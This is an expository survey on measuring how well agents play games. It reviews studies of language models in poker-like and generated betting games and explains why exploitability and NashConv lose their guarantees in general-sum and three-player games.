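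AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc poker. Murgoci and colleagues take its results against equilibrium as evidence that it recognises strong players and plays soundly against them, but breaking even doesn't rule out large weaknesses. They computed best responses to the flawed players but report none to AlphaExploitem. Computing an exact one is infeasible because AlphaExploitem's policy depends on every earlier hand of a session. They could have trained an opponent to exploit it, as researchers did with KataGo, to get a lower bound on its exploitability.

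The published figures show that AlphaExploitem is exploitable to some extent. One of its Kuhn training opponents, the "nit", bets and calls only with a king. This strategy is not a gift in either seat, since every equilibrium policy earns exactly the game value against it. A best response wins 0.25 per hand. If AlphaExploitem had made no profit from the nit and the maximum from the other six training opponents, its average would have been 0.37, slightly less than the 0.38 reported. It must therefore have left equilibrium to exploit the nit, so an opponent could play like the nit until AlphaExploitem deviated, then change tactics and hold it below the game value.

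None of the flawed players changes its play in response to AlphaExploitem, so the tests include no opponent that feigns a weakness. The averages and the match against equilibrium don't show how much such an opponent would win.

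## How do language models play these games?

The strongest language models of 2026 make few costly mistakes in small betting games that are new to them, and they break even against exact equilibrium play. But they rarely randomise when equilibrium play requires it, and the published tests don't show how much a well-prepared opponent could win from them. Older and smaller models do much worse.

### What makes language models hard to test

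Kuhn published the solution to his game in 1950, and it probably appears many times in language models' training data. A model that produces the right table of probabilities may have memorized it, and might fail in a similar game with different payoffs. Researchers call this problem contamination, and they can avoid it by inventing new games.

A language model can also describe one policy and play another. Suppose a model in the second seat of Kuhn poker writes down the equilibrium policy, including a bluff with a third of its jacks, but never bluffs when it plays. The policy it wrote has no shortfall, but the one it plays has the non-bluffer's shortfall of 1/9 of a chip per hand, so a tester has to decide which to score.

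Estimating the policy that a model plays can take many queries. If the model answers without reasoning first, a researcher with access to its output probabilities can read the probability of each action from them. If it reasons first, its action depends on the reasoning it writes, which can vary from one answer to the next, so the researcher has to ask the same question many times. Even with 100 answers, the estimated probability of an action has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Asking 100 times at every information state takes 1,200 answers in Kuhn poker and 93,600 in Leduc poker. The remaining sampling errors raise measured exploitability, as they do for agents that search.

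### Generated betting games

To avoid contamination, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new two-player zero-sum card games with betting and hidden cards. Kuhn and Leduc poker belong to the same family, but the generator can add auctions, simultaneous choices, peeks at the opponent's cards and phases that occur only under certain conditions. The program tested each game with random play and rejected it if, for example, one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

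One of these games uses eight cards, from tens to kings in two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, antes three and receives three cards. The suits in a player's hand determine whether they get to peek at one of the opponent's cards. There are up to two rounds of betting. Before the second, each player has another chance to peek, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the showdown, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus three for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king.

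Twelve language models played over 40,000 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three more in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. They played every deal twice, switching seats. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating and Llama 3.3 70B by far the lowest. Their ratings differ by 3.3, which means Astra would win about 1.6 chips per deal against Llama, because the difference counts both Astra's gain and Llama's loss. Astra's lead over the next three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) is too small to be sure of.

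New rules stop a model from remembering a solution, but general knowledge of poker could still help. The strongest models' lead grew with distance from poker, whereas it should have been largest in games close to Kuhn or Leduc poker if recognising poker were the main advantage. This trend disappeared once the researchers accounted for the games' complexity. They also used the 50 games to predict how ten models would do in ten newly generated ones, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96.

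### Results against exact equilibria

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium policies, with each deal played from both seats.

The five frontier models, the strongest in this group, averaged −0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28. No player can beat an equilibrium strategy on average when playing both seats equally often, so the positive part of that interval reflects only luck. The result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost a quarter of a chip per deal. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.32.

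The researchers measured play more precisely by calculating the regret of each of the 66,306 decisions that models made in 24 of the solved games during the tournament. Regret here means how many chips the chosen action gave up compared with the best action if both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. The researchers also ranked the 50 games by difficulty.

| Models | Zero-regret decisions, easiest third of games | Zero-regret decisions, hardest third of games |
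|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 98% | 93% |
| Weakest models | 89% | 69% |

Astra chose a zero-regret action in 99.1% of its decisions overall, and in at least 98.6% in every third of the games when ranked by difficulty. Most of the other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% in the hardest third. However, the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in that third. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and they include those where the models differ most.

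Like breaking even against the equilibrium, these percentages don't reveal frequency mistakes. A player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors would score 100%.

### Failure to randomise

To test randomisation separately, Shadarevian and colleagues found information states where equilibrium play requires mixing between actions, and gave each model the same prompt ten times at each state. Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these states. The strongest models nearly always chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability, while weaker models more often settled on the less probable one.

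The researchers measured the distance between each model's answers and the equilibrium probabilities. For example, if the equilibrium bets 70% of the time and a model always bets, the distance is 0.3. But even a player who bets with probability 0.7 usually wouldn't bet exactly seven times in ten, and that player's average distance would be 0.11. The researchers subtracted this average, so the model that always bets scores 0.19. A score of zero means the answers look like equilibrium play.

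| Model | Distance from the equilibrium mix | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.48 |

The table omits three Google models because the researchers called them with a fixed random seed, which made their ten answers repeat. The researchers conclude that no model mixes as the equilibrium does, but GPT-5.4's interval reaches zero, so this test can't rule out equilibrium mixing for GPT-5.4.

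Astra scores much better in the tournament data, at 0.02, but the tournament reached each of these information states only a few times. With so few samples, the correction for sampling error can hide a lack of randomisation. If a state came up only once, a model that always bets would again have a distance of 0.3, and would score better than a model that truly bets 70% of the time, whose average distance would be 0.42.

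Not randomising may also have been a reasonable response to the instructions. The researchers told the models to maximise their expected chips, and their opponents couldn't remember earlier deals. Against any fixed opponent, some deterministic policy does as well as the best mixture. The test doesn't show whether the models would randomise better if they were told that the opponent knew their habits.

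#### How much an opponent could gain

Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated how much an opponent could gain by exploiting this lack of randomisation. They kept each model's own answers at the states where the equilibrium strategy randomises between actions, assumed equilibrium play everywhere else, and computed a best response to the combined policy. The best response gains about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest.

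These gains are small, but they don't measure the exploitability of the models' whole policies. In Kuhn poker, a first player who follows the $a = 0$ equilibrium but bluffs with every jack would pass all of these tests. None of its decisions has any regret against an equilibrium opponent. It also calls at the equilibrium rate of one third with a queen facing a bet, which is the only situation where every first-player equilibrium has to mix. Yet it loses 7/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who plays the best response, because it never opens with a bet on a king. A language model that made the same kind of error would look close to perfect in these tests. To find the error, a researcher would have to combine all of the model's own choices into one policy and compute the best response to it.

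#### A bluff that everyone calls

One of the generated games shows how equilibrium reasoning can do badly in a tournament. It has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen, so that player's opponent can only be betting with a jack or a king. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which the opponent bets every king and bluffs with 9/13 of jacks. The player with the queen then does equally well by calling or folding.

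In the tournament, players almost always held the king when they bet. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was right against opponents that never bluffed. Llama 3.3 70B called with every queen, and Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against it. Astra's rating in this game was 0.95 below average, even though it ranked first overall.

Llama also called Astra's bets with kings, so those bets would win back on average what the bluffs lost if Astra bluffed at the equilibrium rate, but not if it bluffed with every jack. Even equilibrium play would earn less against Llama than never bluffing, which is the best response to an opponent who always calls. A low rating in this game is therefore weak evidence of a bad policy, especially since Astra met only one opponent in most of the games.

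### Opponents whose strategy is known

In a separate experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs. In some but not all matches, the prompt included the opponent's program and a plain description of what it does.

Knowing the program raised the models' results by an average of 0.72 chips per deal, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. This figure, too, counts the player's gain and the opponent's loss together. In five of the games, the researchers computed the best and worst possible responses to each program and placed the models on a scale from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best).

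| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from sampling error. Three models from different companies, along with the smaller Gemma, came close to a perfect best response when given the opponent's policy. Llama did no better when shown the program than without it.

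The lower scores against hidden programs aren't surprising, because a model can learn very little about its opponent from a single deal. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could learn the programs' habits over many deals. It does suggest that an opponent could exploit a model with predictable habits if it had a description of them, since several current models can turn such a description into nearly the best counter-strategy.

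### Payoff tables without names

Nie and colleagues used zero-sum games written as tables of random whole numbers instead of a card game. They gave the tables to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and asked it for both players' equilibrium probabilities. The model had no trouble with famous games it could name, but it found acceptable answers for only 34% of the two-by-two tables, 18% of the three-by-three and 2% of the five-by-five. Giving the model solved examples first lowered its success rate on two-by-two tables to 10%.

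The researchers then trained the model on two-by-two and three-by-three games, either to copy a solver's answers or with a reward that was higher when its own answer was less exploitable. As before, success means that half of NashConv is less than a tenth of the payoff range. For the rows marked "best of four", the model answered each question four times and only the least exploitable answer counted.

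| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solver answers, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on solver answers, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained on exploitability, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
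| Trained on exploitability, first answer | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |

After the model learned from solver answers, the best of its four answers was acceptable in 61% of five-by-five games, up from 2%. These games were larger than any in its training. Its first answer was acceptable 33% of the time, up from zero. The 33% figure is closer to what a user would get, because a user couldn't pick out the best of four answers without calculating their exploitability.

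Difficulty with randomising doesn't explain most of the untrained model's failure. In a random two-by-two game with four different payoffs, an entry gives a deterministic equilibrium if it is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. The entry must therefore be lower than its row neighbour and higher than its column neighbour, which is one of six equally likely orderings of the three numbers. At most one of the four entries can qualify, so about two thirds of these games have an equilibrium without randomising. The simple rule in the table's third row takes advantage of this and succeeds more than twice as often as the untrained model.

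The rule also does well in three-by-three games, although only 30% of random ones have a deterministic equilibrium. Most of its successes there must therefore be policies that pass the test without being equilibria. This makes the pass mark lenient for a test of exact equilibrium play, but the untrained model still usually missed it.

#### What the trained model learned

Both training methods stopped working at around twelve actions per player. To find out why, Nie and colleagues took three-by-three games and added useless actions until the tables were twelve-by-twelve. Each added action was worse than the original ones whatever the opponent did, at least once the opponent's useless actions were ignored, so the equilibrium stayed the same. The model trained on solver answers succeeded in 95% of these games, compared with 1% of ordinary twelve-by-twelve games. When the three-by-three games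 were padded with random payoffs instead, it succeeded in only 6%.

The trained model could write out twelve probabilities and recognise actions that a player should never take, but it couldn't solve a large game in which most actions mattered. Its answers were nearly as good when the researchers reordered the rows or rescaled the payoffs, as one would expect if it had learned something more general than memorised tables.

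All of these scores are for probabilities that the model wrote down. Nie and colleagues didn't have it play the games, so their results don't show whether it would choose its actions with those probabilities. The untrained model's low scores also come from one small model answering in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a readable answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence of how well it can reason.

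### Where the reasoning goes wrong

#### Knowing more than the model acts on

A model might play badly because it misjudges the situation, or because it fails to act on a correct judgement. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to separate these causes in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one experiment, a model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent who chose between its actions with fixed probabilities that the model didn't know. The payoffs were random and the games weren't zero-sum.

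The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it acted. They also asked the model to state its own estimate. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate, so the model's internal activity contained useful information that its stated estimates did not reflect.

Llama also didn't use this information fully. In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than Llama's own policy. That percentage counts even small gains, so a policy that took the better action 99% of the time could still count as worse. The size of the gap is more informative. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and a best response to the probe's estimate would have achieved nearly all of the rest.

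Part of the problem was the model's preference for the letter A. It often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but with a much lower probability when it was labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter. Anyone estimating how often a language model bluffs therefore needs to vary the labels too, or the estimate may partly reflect a label preference.

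The models may also fail before the last step. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in the direction that the probe had identified, play moved the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The probe may have picked up information that the models contain but mostly don't use to choose actions. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the gap largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

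#### Mistakes in poker reasoning

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (ICLR 2026) describes similar mismatches in poker. Models played 100 hands of Leduc poker against each of four trained programs, playing the same deals from both seats. Against a policy computed with CFR+, GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost 8 chips, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B lost 114. GPT-4o and o4-mini both beat the programs trained with NFSP and DQN.

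A player can win or lose more than ten chips in a single Leduc hand, so a loss of 8 chips over 100 hands could easily be luck. The small model's loss is harder to explain as luck. These totals do not measure exploitability.

The researchers also read the models' explanations and found three recurring faults. Some explanations relied on rules of thumb where calculation was needed. Others contained factual errors, as when GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand in Texas hold'em, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Some models also reasoned correctly but didn't act on their reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

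The researchers tried to correct these faults by training a model on about 5,000 expert decisions with explanations, then rewarding it with signals from a CFR solver. The model's explanations became more like a professional's, but its play remained too inaccurate. They then taught the model to call a poker solver, which returned a recommended action and figures such as the chance of winning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that this system, ToolPoker, outplayed the earlier methods. A test of such a system mostly measures the solver's policy, plus any mistakes the model makes in calling the solver or following its recommendations.

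#### Bids that reveal the hand

Liar's Poker is a bluffing game similar to Liar's Dice. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) uses a small version in which two players each hold three hidden digits from 1 to 3. The players make increasing bids on how often a digit appears across both hands, and a player whose bid is challenged may make one higher bid instead of standing by it. The researchers used R-NaD to train an agent called Solly for this game, then had it play 1,000 hands against each of two language models. Solly won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, a model that reasons before it answers.

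Both language models chose their bids deterministically, from the probability that a bid was true, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. A player who does this reveals information about its hand. For example, a player might bid "three twos" only if that is more likely than not to be true. With two twos in its own hand, it needs at least one more among the opponent's three digits, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. With only one two, it needs at least two more, which has a probability of 26%. The bid therefore shows that the player holds at least two twos, so an opponent with one two knows that the bid is true and shouldn't challenge it.

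Dewey and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them lost to Solly when they played without help. When the prompt included Solly's own action probabilities at each decision, most did better, and some finished ahead of Solly. With these probabilities, GPT-5.4 also used only about 930 reasoning tokens per decision, down from 4,050.

Solly was exploitable. A DQN agent trained specifically against it won 12 units per 100 hands, which is a lower bound on what a best response would win. The researchers didn't train such an opponent against the language models. However, Solly won 19 units per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and 9 from o3, which gives a rough lower bound on what a best response would win from each.

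### Training language models by self-play

Self-play has produced strong poker programs, and researchers have begun to use it on language models. A 2025 project called MARSHAL trained models through self-play in competitive and cooperative games. According to Nie and colleagues' summary, the models improved in games they hadn't trained on and in other reasoning tasks. Such improvements don't show that a model has come closer to equilibrium. Kuhn poker would be an easy place to check, because 1,200 answers before training and 1,200 after would give a rough estimate of how exploitability had changed.

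One obvious way of setting up self-play can fail completely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. It samples several answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the better answers more likely. Suppose that each answer $y_k$ contains strategies for both seats of a zero-sum game. If a program scores it as $r_k$ in one seat and $-r_k$ in the other, and puts both scores in the same group, the average is always zero. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the scores, the update from that answer is

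$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla \log \pi(y_k) \;+\; \frac{-r_k}{\sigma}\nabla \log \pi(y_k) \;=\; 0,$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y_k)$ is the change that would make the answer more likely. The two scores push equally hard in opposite directions, so the model learns nothing from the game. Nie and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect self-play between separate copies of a model.

Their exploitability reward avoids the problem because it scores each answer on its own, but results varied widely between training runs. The 37% success rate in five-by-five games averages three runs that reached 58%, 40% and 14%. The reward also carried over to a new kind of payoff less well than copying a solver did, though they had suggested it might do better. In eight-by-eight games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, the models trained on exploitability averaged 36%, with large differences between runs,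 while those trained on solver answers averaged 49%.

### Why some results look strong and others weak

Some of the difference comes from how each test measures success. A player that always shows heads in matching pennies, in either seat, breaks even against the equilibrium and never makes a decision with any regret, so it would get a perfect score on those measures in the generated betting games. But on the scale that Nie and colleagues use, its exploitability is 0.5, five times the pass mark. The tasks also differ, since a model in a betting game has to choose one good action at a time, while a model given a payoff table has to write down a complete policy for both players.

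The models also differ. The studies agree fairly well on the worst results, which come mainly from small models or models released before 2026. Llama 3.3 70B couldn't exploit an opponent's program even when the program was in the prompt, and the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B failed to act on information that a probe could read from its internal activity. The near-perfect decisions come from 2026 models that could reason at length before acting. More reasoning seems to help somewhat. All four model families that Shadarevian and colleagues tested at both low and high reasoning settings won more chips at the high setting, though the difference was statistically clear in only one.

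Game size also affects how well models play. GPT-5.4 ranked near the top in the generated games but lost to near-equilibrium play in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which uses full no-limit hold'em. The generated games that the researchers could solve were mostly the easier ones, and even among these, frontier models made more mistakes as the games got harder.

None of these studies measured the exploitability of a frontier model's whole policy, even in a game as small as Kuhn poker. A researcher could do so by asking the model for an action 100 times at each of the twelve information states and computing the best response to the resulting action frequencies. Changing the cards, labels and payoffs first would keep the model from relying on the published solution.

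## Which measures stop working when the game is not zero-sum?

Exploitability no longer limits how much an agent can lose once the players share some interests or a third player joins. A NashConv of zero still means that no player can gain by changing only its own policy, but it does not guarantee what a player earns against other opponents.

The guarantee rests on three properties of two-player zero-sum games.

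1. A player earns the same in every equilibrium, because the game has a single value.
2. Equilibria are interchangeable, so policies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired.
3. An opponent that maximises its own payoff minimises the agent's, so the opponent's best response is also the agent's worst case.

### Two players with some interests in common

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Mutual defection has a NashConv of zero, because a player who switched to cooperation would earn 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 4, because each player could gain 2 by defecting. A researcher who chose the pair with the lower NashConv would pick the defectors, who earn a third as much as the cooperators.

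The prisoner's dilemma keeps all three properties. It has one equilibrium, and the opponent's best response, defection, is also the worst case for the agent. But the players' total payoff varies from 2 to 6. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so exploitability cannot fail to account for such an outcome.

Equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable in coordination games, such as two drivers each choosing a side of the road. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a version in which two players each choose $a$ or $b$, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If one agent learned $a$ in self-play and another, trained separately, learned $b$, each has a NashConv of 0 with its own training partner, but when paired with each other they both earn 0 and have a NashConv of 2.

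The third property fails here too. The best response to an agent that always chooses $a$ is to choose $a$, which is also the best outcome for the agent, so an opponent can harm the agent only by lowering its own payoff.

The battle of the sexes has no single value either. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes a version in which a wife and husband each go to the opera or the football. They earn nothing if they go to different places. If they both go to the opera, she earns 3 and he earns 2, and if they both go to the football, she earns 2 and he earns 3. Both of these outcomes are pure equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5 and earns only 1.2 on average. The wife's equilibrium payoff could therefore be 3, 2 or 1.2, so her policy can't be measured by how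 far it falls below the value of the game.

### Three players

Zero-sum payoffs don't remove the problems of general-sum games when there are three players. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The battle of the sexes keeps all its problems in this form.

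*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, gives a three-player example of another problem. Player A always shows heads, while B and C each choose heads or tails. A wins a point from B if their coins match and loses one to B if they differ. B wins a point from C if their coins match and loses one to C if they differ.

Suppose C always shows heads. B then breaks even with either choice, since whatever it wins from one neighbour it loses to the other. C has no reason to switch as long as B shows tails at least half of the time. So B can show tails with any probability $t$ from 1/2 to 1, and every choice gives an equilibrium with payoffs

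$$A: 1 - 2t, \qquad B: 0, \qquad C: 2t - 1 .$$

At $t = 1/2$ everyone breaks even, and at $t = 1$ player A loses a point to C. B decides which of these happens, and its own payoff is the same either way. C could guarantee an average of 0 by showing heads half the time, but no equilibrium includes that policy. B would respond by always showing tails, and C would then want to go back to heads.

#### Three-player Kuhn poker

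The same thing happens in three-player Kuhn poker, a more natural game. It adds an ace to the deck, so each of the three players gets one of four cards. Everyone antes one chip, one player may bet a chip, and the others call or fold in turn. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out a large family of exact equilibria by hand, after studying solutions that a version of CFR had produced.

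In every equilibrium of this family, the first player starts by checking. The second player may then bluff with either of its two lowest cards up to a quarter of the time, adjusting the rest of its play to match. If $\beta$ is the larger of those two bluffing rates, the players' average payoffs in chips per hand are

$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\right), \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{48}, \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{24}(1 + \beta).$$

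| | No such bluffs ($\beta = 0$) | Most bluffs ($\beta = 1/4$) |
|---|---|---|
| First player | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| Second player | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| Third player | +1/24 | +5/96 |

The second player can therefore move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third without losing anything. The largest transfer increases the first player's loss by half, and the first player can't improve its result by changing its policy alone. NashConv is zero throughout. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller version of the game when the pot is large enough, and noted that it could matter in repeated play. A second player could use it to reward one opponent and punish the other.

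Szafron and colleagues also show how players can lose by drawing their policies from different equilibria. In one equilibrium, the third player sometimes bluffs with the lowest card after two checks. If the first player then folds, the second player can reasonably call now and then with the second-lowest card. In another equilibrium, the third player bluffs only with the second-lowest card, so a second player holding that card knows the bet isn't a bluff and always loses by calling. If the second player keeps its policy from the first equilibrium while the third player uses the policy from the other, the second player's loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand.

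Some policies in the family avoid this, but only if all the opponents also play policies from the family. The second player is safe if it bluffs equally often with the two lowest cards, and the third player is safe if it never bluffs with the lowest card.

#### Two opponents at once

NashConv measures only what each player could gain by switching strategy alone, so it can miss what two opponents could do together. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game in which one player either relaxes or defends, and the other two each attack that player or each other. A successful attack wins a point from its target. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes while the other two attack each other. If only one of them turned on the first player, it would win a point from that player but lose one to the rival still attacking it, so switching alone gains it nothing. If both turn on the first player,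 each gains a point and the first player loses two. Defending would have guaranteed the first player a payoff of zero, the same as it earns at the equilibrium.

Li and colleagues also report exploitability for three- and four-player Kuhn poker, measured as the players' average gain from switching strategies. In these games it still measures how much players could gain, but it doesn't limit how much any of them could lose.

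#### Equilibrium play without a guarantee

An equilibrium policy can still do well with three players. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one of the safer policies from Szafron and colleagues' family in a three-player Kuhn tournament against ten programs from a class project. The programs used neural networks, CFR, hand-written rules and models of their opponents. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards dealt to each seat. The equilibrium policy finished first, winning about 281,000 chips in total, compared with 254,000 for the runner-up. (The eleven published totals add up to a loss of 177,000 chips, though they should cancel in a zero-sum game, so the lead of 27,000 is less secure than it looks.)

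The result shows that the policy suited these ten opponents. Some were weak, including one that lost over 950,000 chips. In a three-player game, a weak player's losses may go mostly to whoever happens to benefit from its particular mistakes.

### Three quantities that separate

At a two-player zero-sum equilibrium, the agent can't gain by deviating, a self-interested opponent can't reduce its payoff, and that payoff equals its **security level**, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. These three properties don't always hold together at an equilibrium of a stag hunt, which is not zero-sum. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they earn 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0. A hare hunter earns 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both hunt hares.

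The agent in the table trained with a partner that always hunts the stag. The fourth column gives the agent's payoff if the partner switches to its own best response, and the fifth gives the payoff against an opponent that tries only to minimize the agent's payoff.

| Agent's policy | Payoff with training partner | Gain from deviating | Payoff against a self-interested opponent | Payoff against a hostile opponent |
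|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag 80% of the time | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Stag 50% of the time | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always hare | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The security level is 2, the highest number in the last column. An agent judged by its gain from deviating should always hunt the stag, while one judged by its guarantee should always hunt hares. The first two agents lose nothing against a self-interested opponent, because the opponent does better hunting the stag with them than hunting hares. The third agent loses 2.5, because it hunts the stag only half of the time and the opponent therefore does better hunting hares.

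In a zero-sum game, the last two columns would always be equal. MacQueen and Wright handle the difference with a measure called vulnerability, which is the agent's payoff in training minus its lowest payoff against a chosen set of opponents:

$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi, S) = u_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi'_{-i} \in S} u_i(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i}).$$

The agent that always hunts the stag has a vulnerability of 4 if $S$ contains every possible opponent, and zero if $S$ contains only opponents who best-respond.

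### Choosing a measure

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a researcher has to decide which question to ask before choosing a score.

| Question | Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly can a hostile opponent hurt the agent? | Guaranteed payoff, compared with the security level | The agent's lowest expected payoff against any opponents | Assumes opponents will hurt themselves to hurt the agent |
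| Will the players keep to their policies? | Regret, or distance from a correlated equilibrium | The most any player could gain by departing from the observed pattern of play | Can be zero when everyone does badly |
| How good is the outcome for everyone? | Total payoff and lowest payoff | The sum of all players' payoffs, and what the worst-off player earns | Ignores whether anyone would want to deviate |
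| Can the agent cooperate with strangers? | Play with unfamiliar partners | Average payoff with partners from outside its own training | Depends on which partners the researcher chooses |

#### Security level

Moshe Tennenholtz argued that agents should often aim for a guaranteed payoff instead of an equilibrium, because other agents might fail or behave irrationally. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) uses this example from Robert Aumann, with the first player's payoff listed first.

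| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half of the time and earn an average of 3. But the first player's equilibrium strategy guarantees an average of only 2, its payoff when the opponent always chooses right. If the first player instead chooses top three quarters of the time, it averages 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3 against left and 3/4 × 4 = 3 against right. This strategy therefore guarantees the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does.

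The safer policy has a worse NashConv score because the opponent's best response to it is to choose left, and the first player could then gain 3 by switching to bottom. Tennenholtz proves that in two-player games with two actions each, setting aside ties and actions that are never worth taking, a security policy that mixes its actions always earns the player's equilibrium payoff. In a model of many users sharing communication lines, a player can still guarantee 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff.

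The guarantee can also be far below what the players could earn together. In the stag hunt, the security policy is a pure strategy, and two agents who follow it earn 2 each instead of 4.

#### Regret and correlated equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies of two players with no regret form an equilibrium. In other games, the record of how often the players chose each combination of actions approaches equilibrium, but their separate average policies may not.

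Suppose the couple in the battle of the sexes flip a coin, and both go to the opera on heads and the football on tails. They average 2.5 each, and neither wants to deviate after seeing the coin. This is a **correlated equilibrium**, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by abandoning the plan before seeing their recommendation. This is equivalent to no fixed policy having done better in hindsight, so in any finite game, if every player's average regret goes to zero, their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The largest average regret among the players measures how far their play is from that set.

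Learners who react to each other can coordinate through their shared history, without a coin. A problem arises when a researcher takes one agent's average policy and uses it elsewhere. On average, each member of the couple goes to the opera half of the time, but if they choose independently, they meet only half of the time and earn 1.25 each. Either could earn 1.5 by always going to their own favourite, so the average policies have a NashConv of 0.5, even though the joint play they came from had no regret.

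#### Total and lowest payoff

Total payoff ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas NashConv ranks them in the wrong order. But total payoff can hide a very unequal split, since 10 for one player and nothing for the other scores higher than 4 each. Ranking outcomes by the lowest payoff avoids this problem but overcorrects, placing 4 each above a split of 3 and 100.

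Adding players' payoffs together also makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Doubling one player's payoffs changes nobody's incentives and leaves the equilibria the same, but it can change which outcome has the highest total.

#### Play with unfamiliar partners

A researcher can measure cooperation by pairing agents from separate training runs. In the game of matching $a$ or $b$, suppose half of the runs settle on $a$ and half on $b$. Every agent earns 1 with its own training partner, but only about 1/2 on average with partners from other runs.

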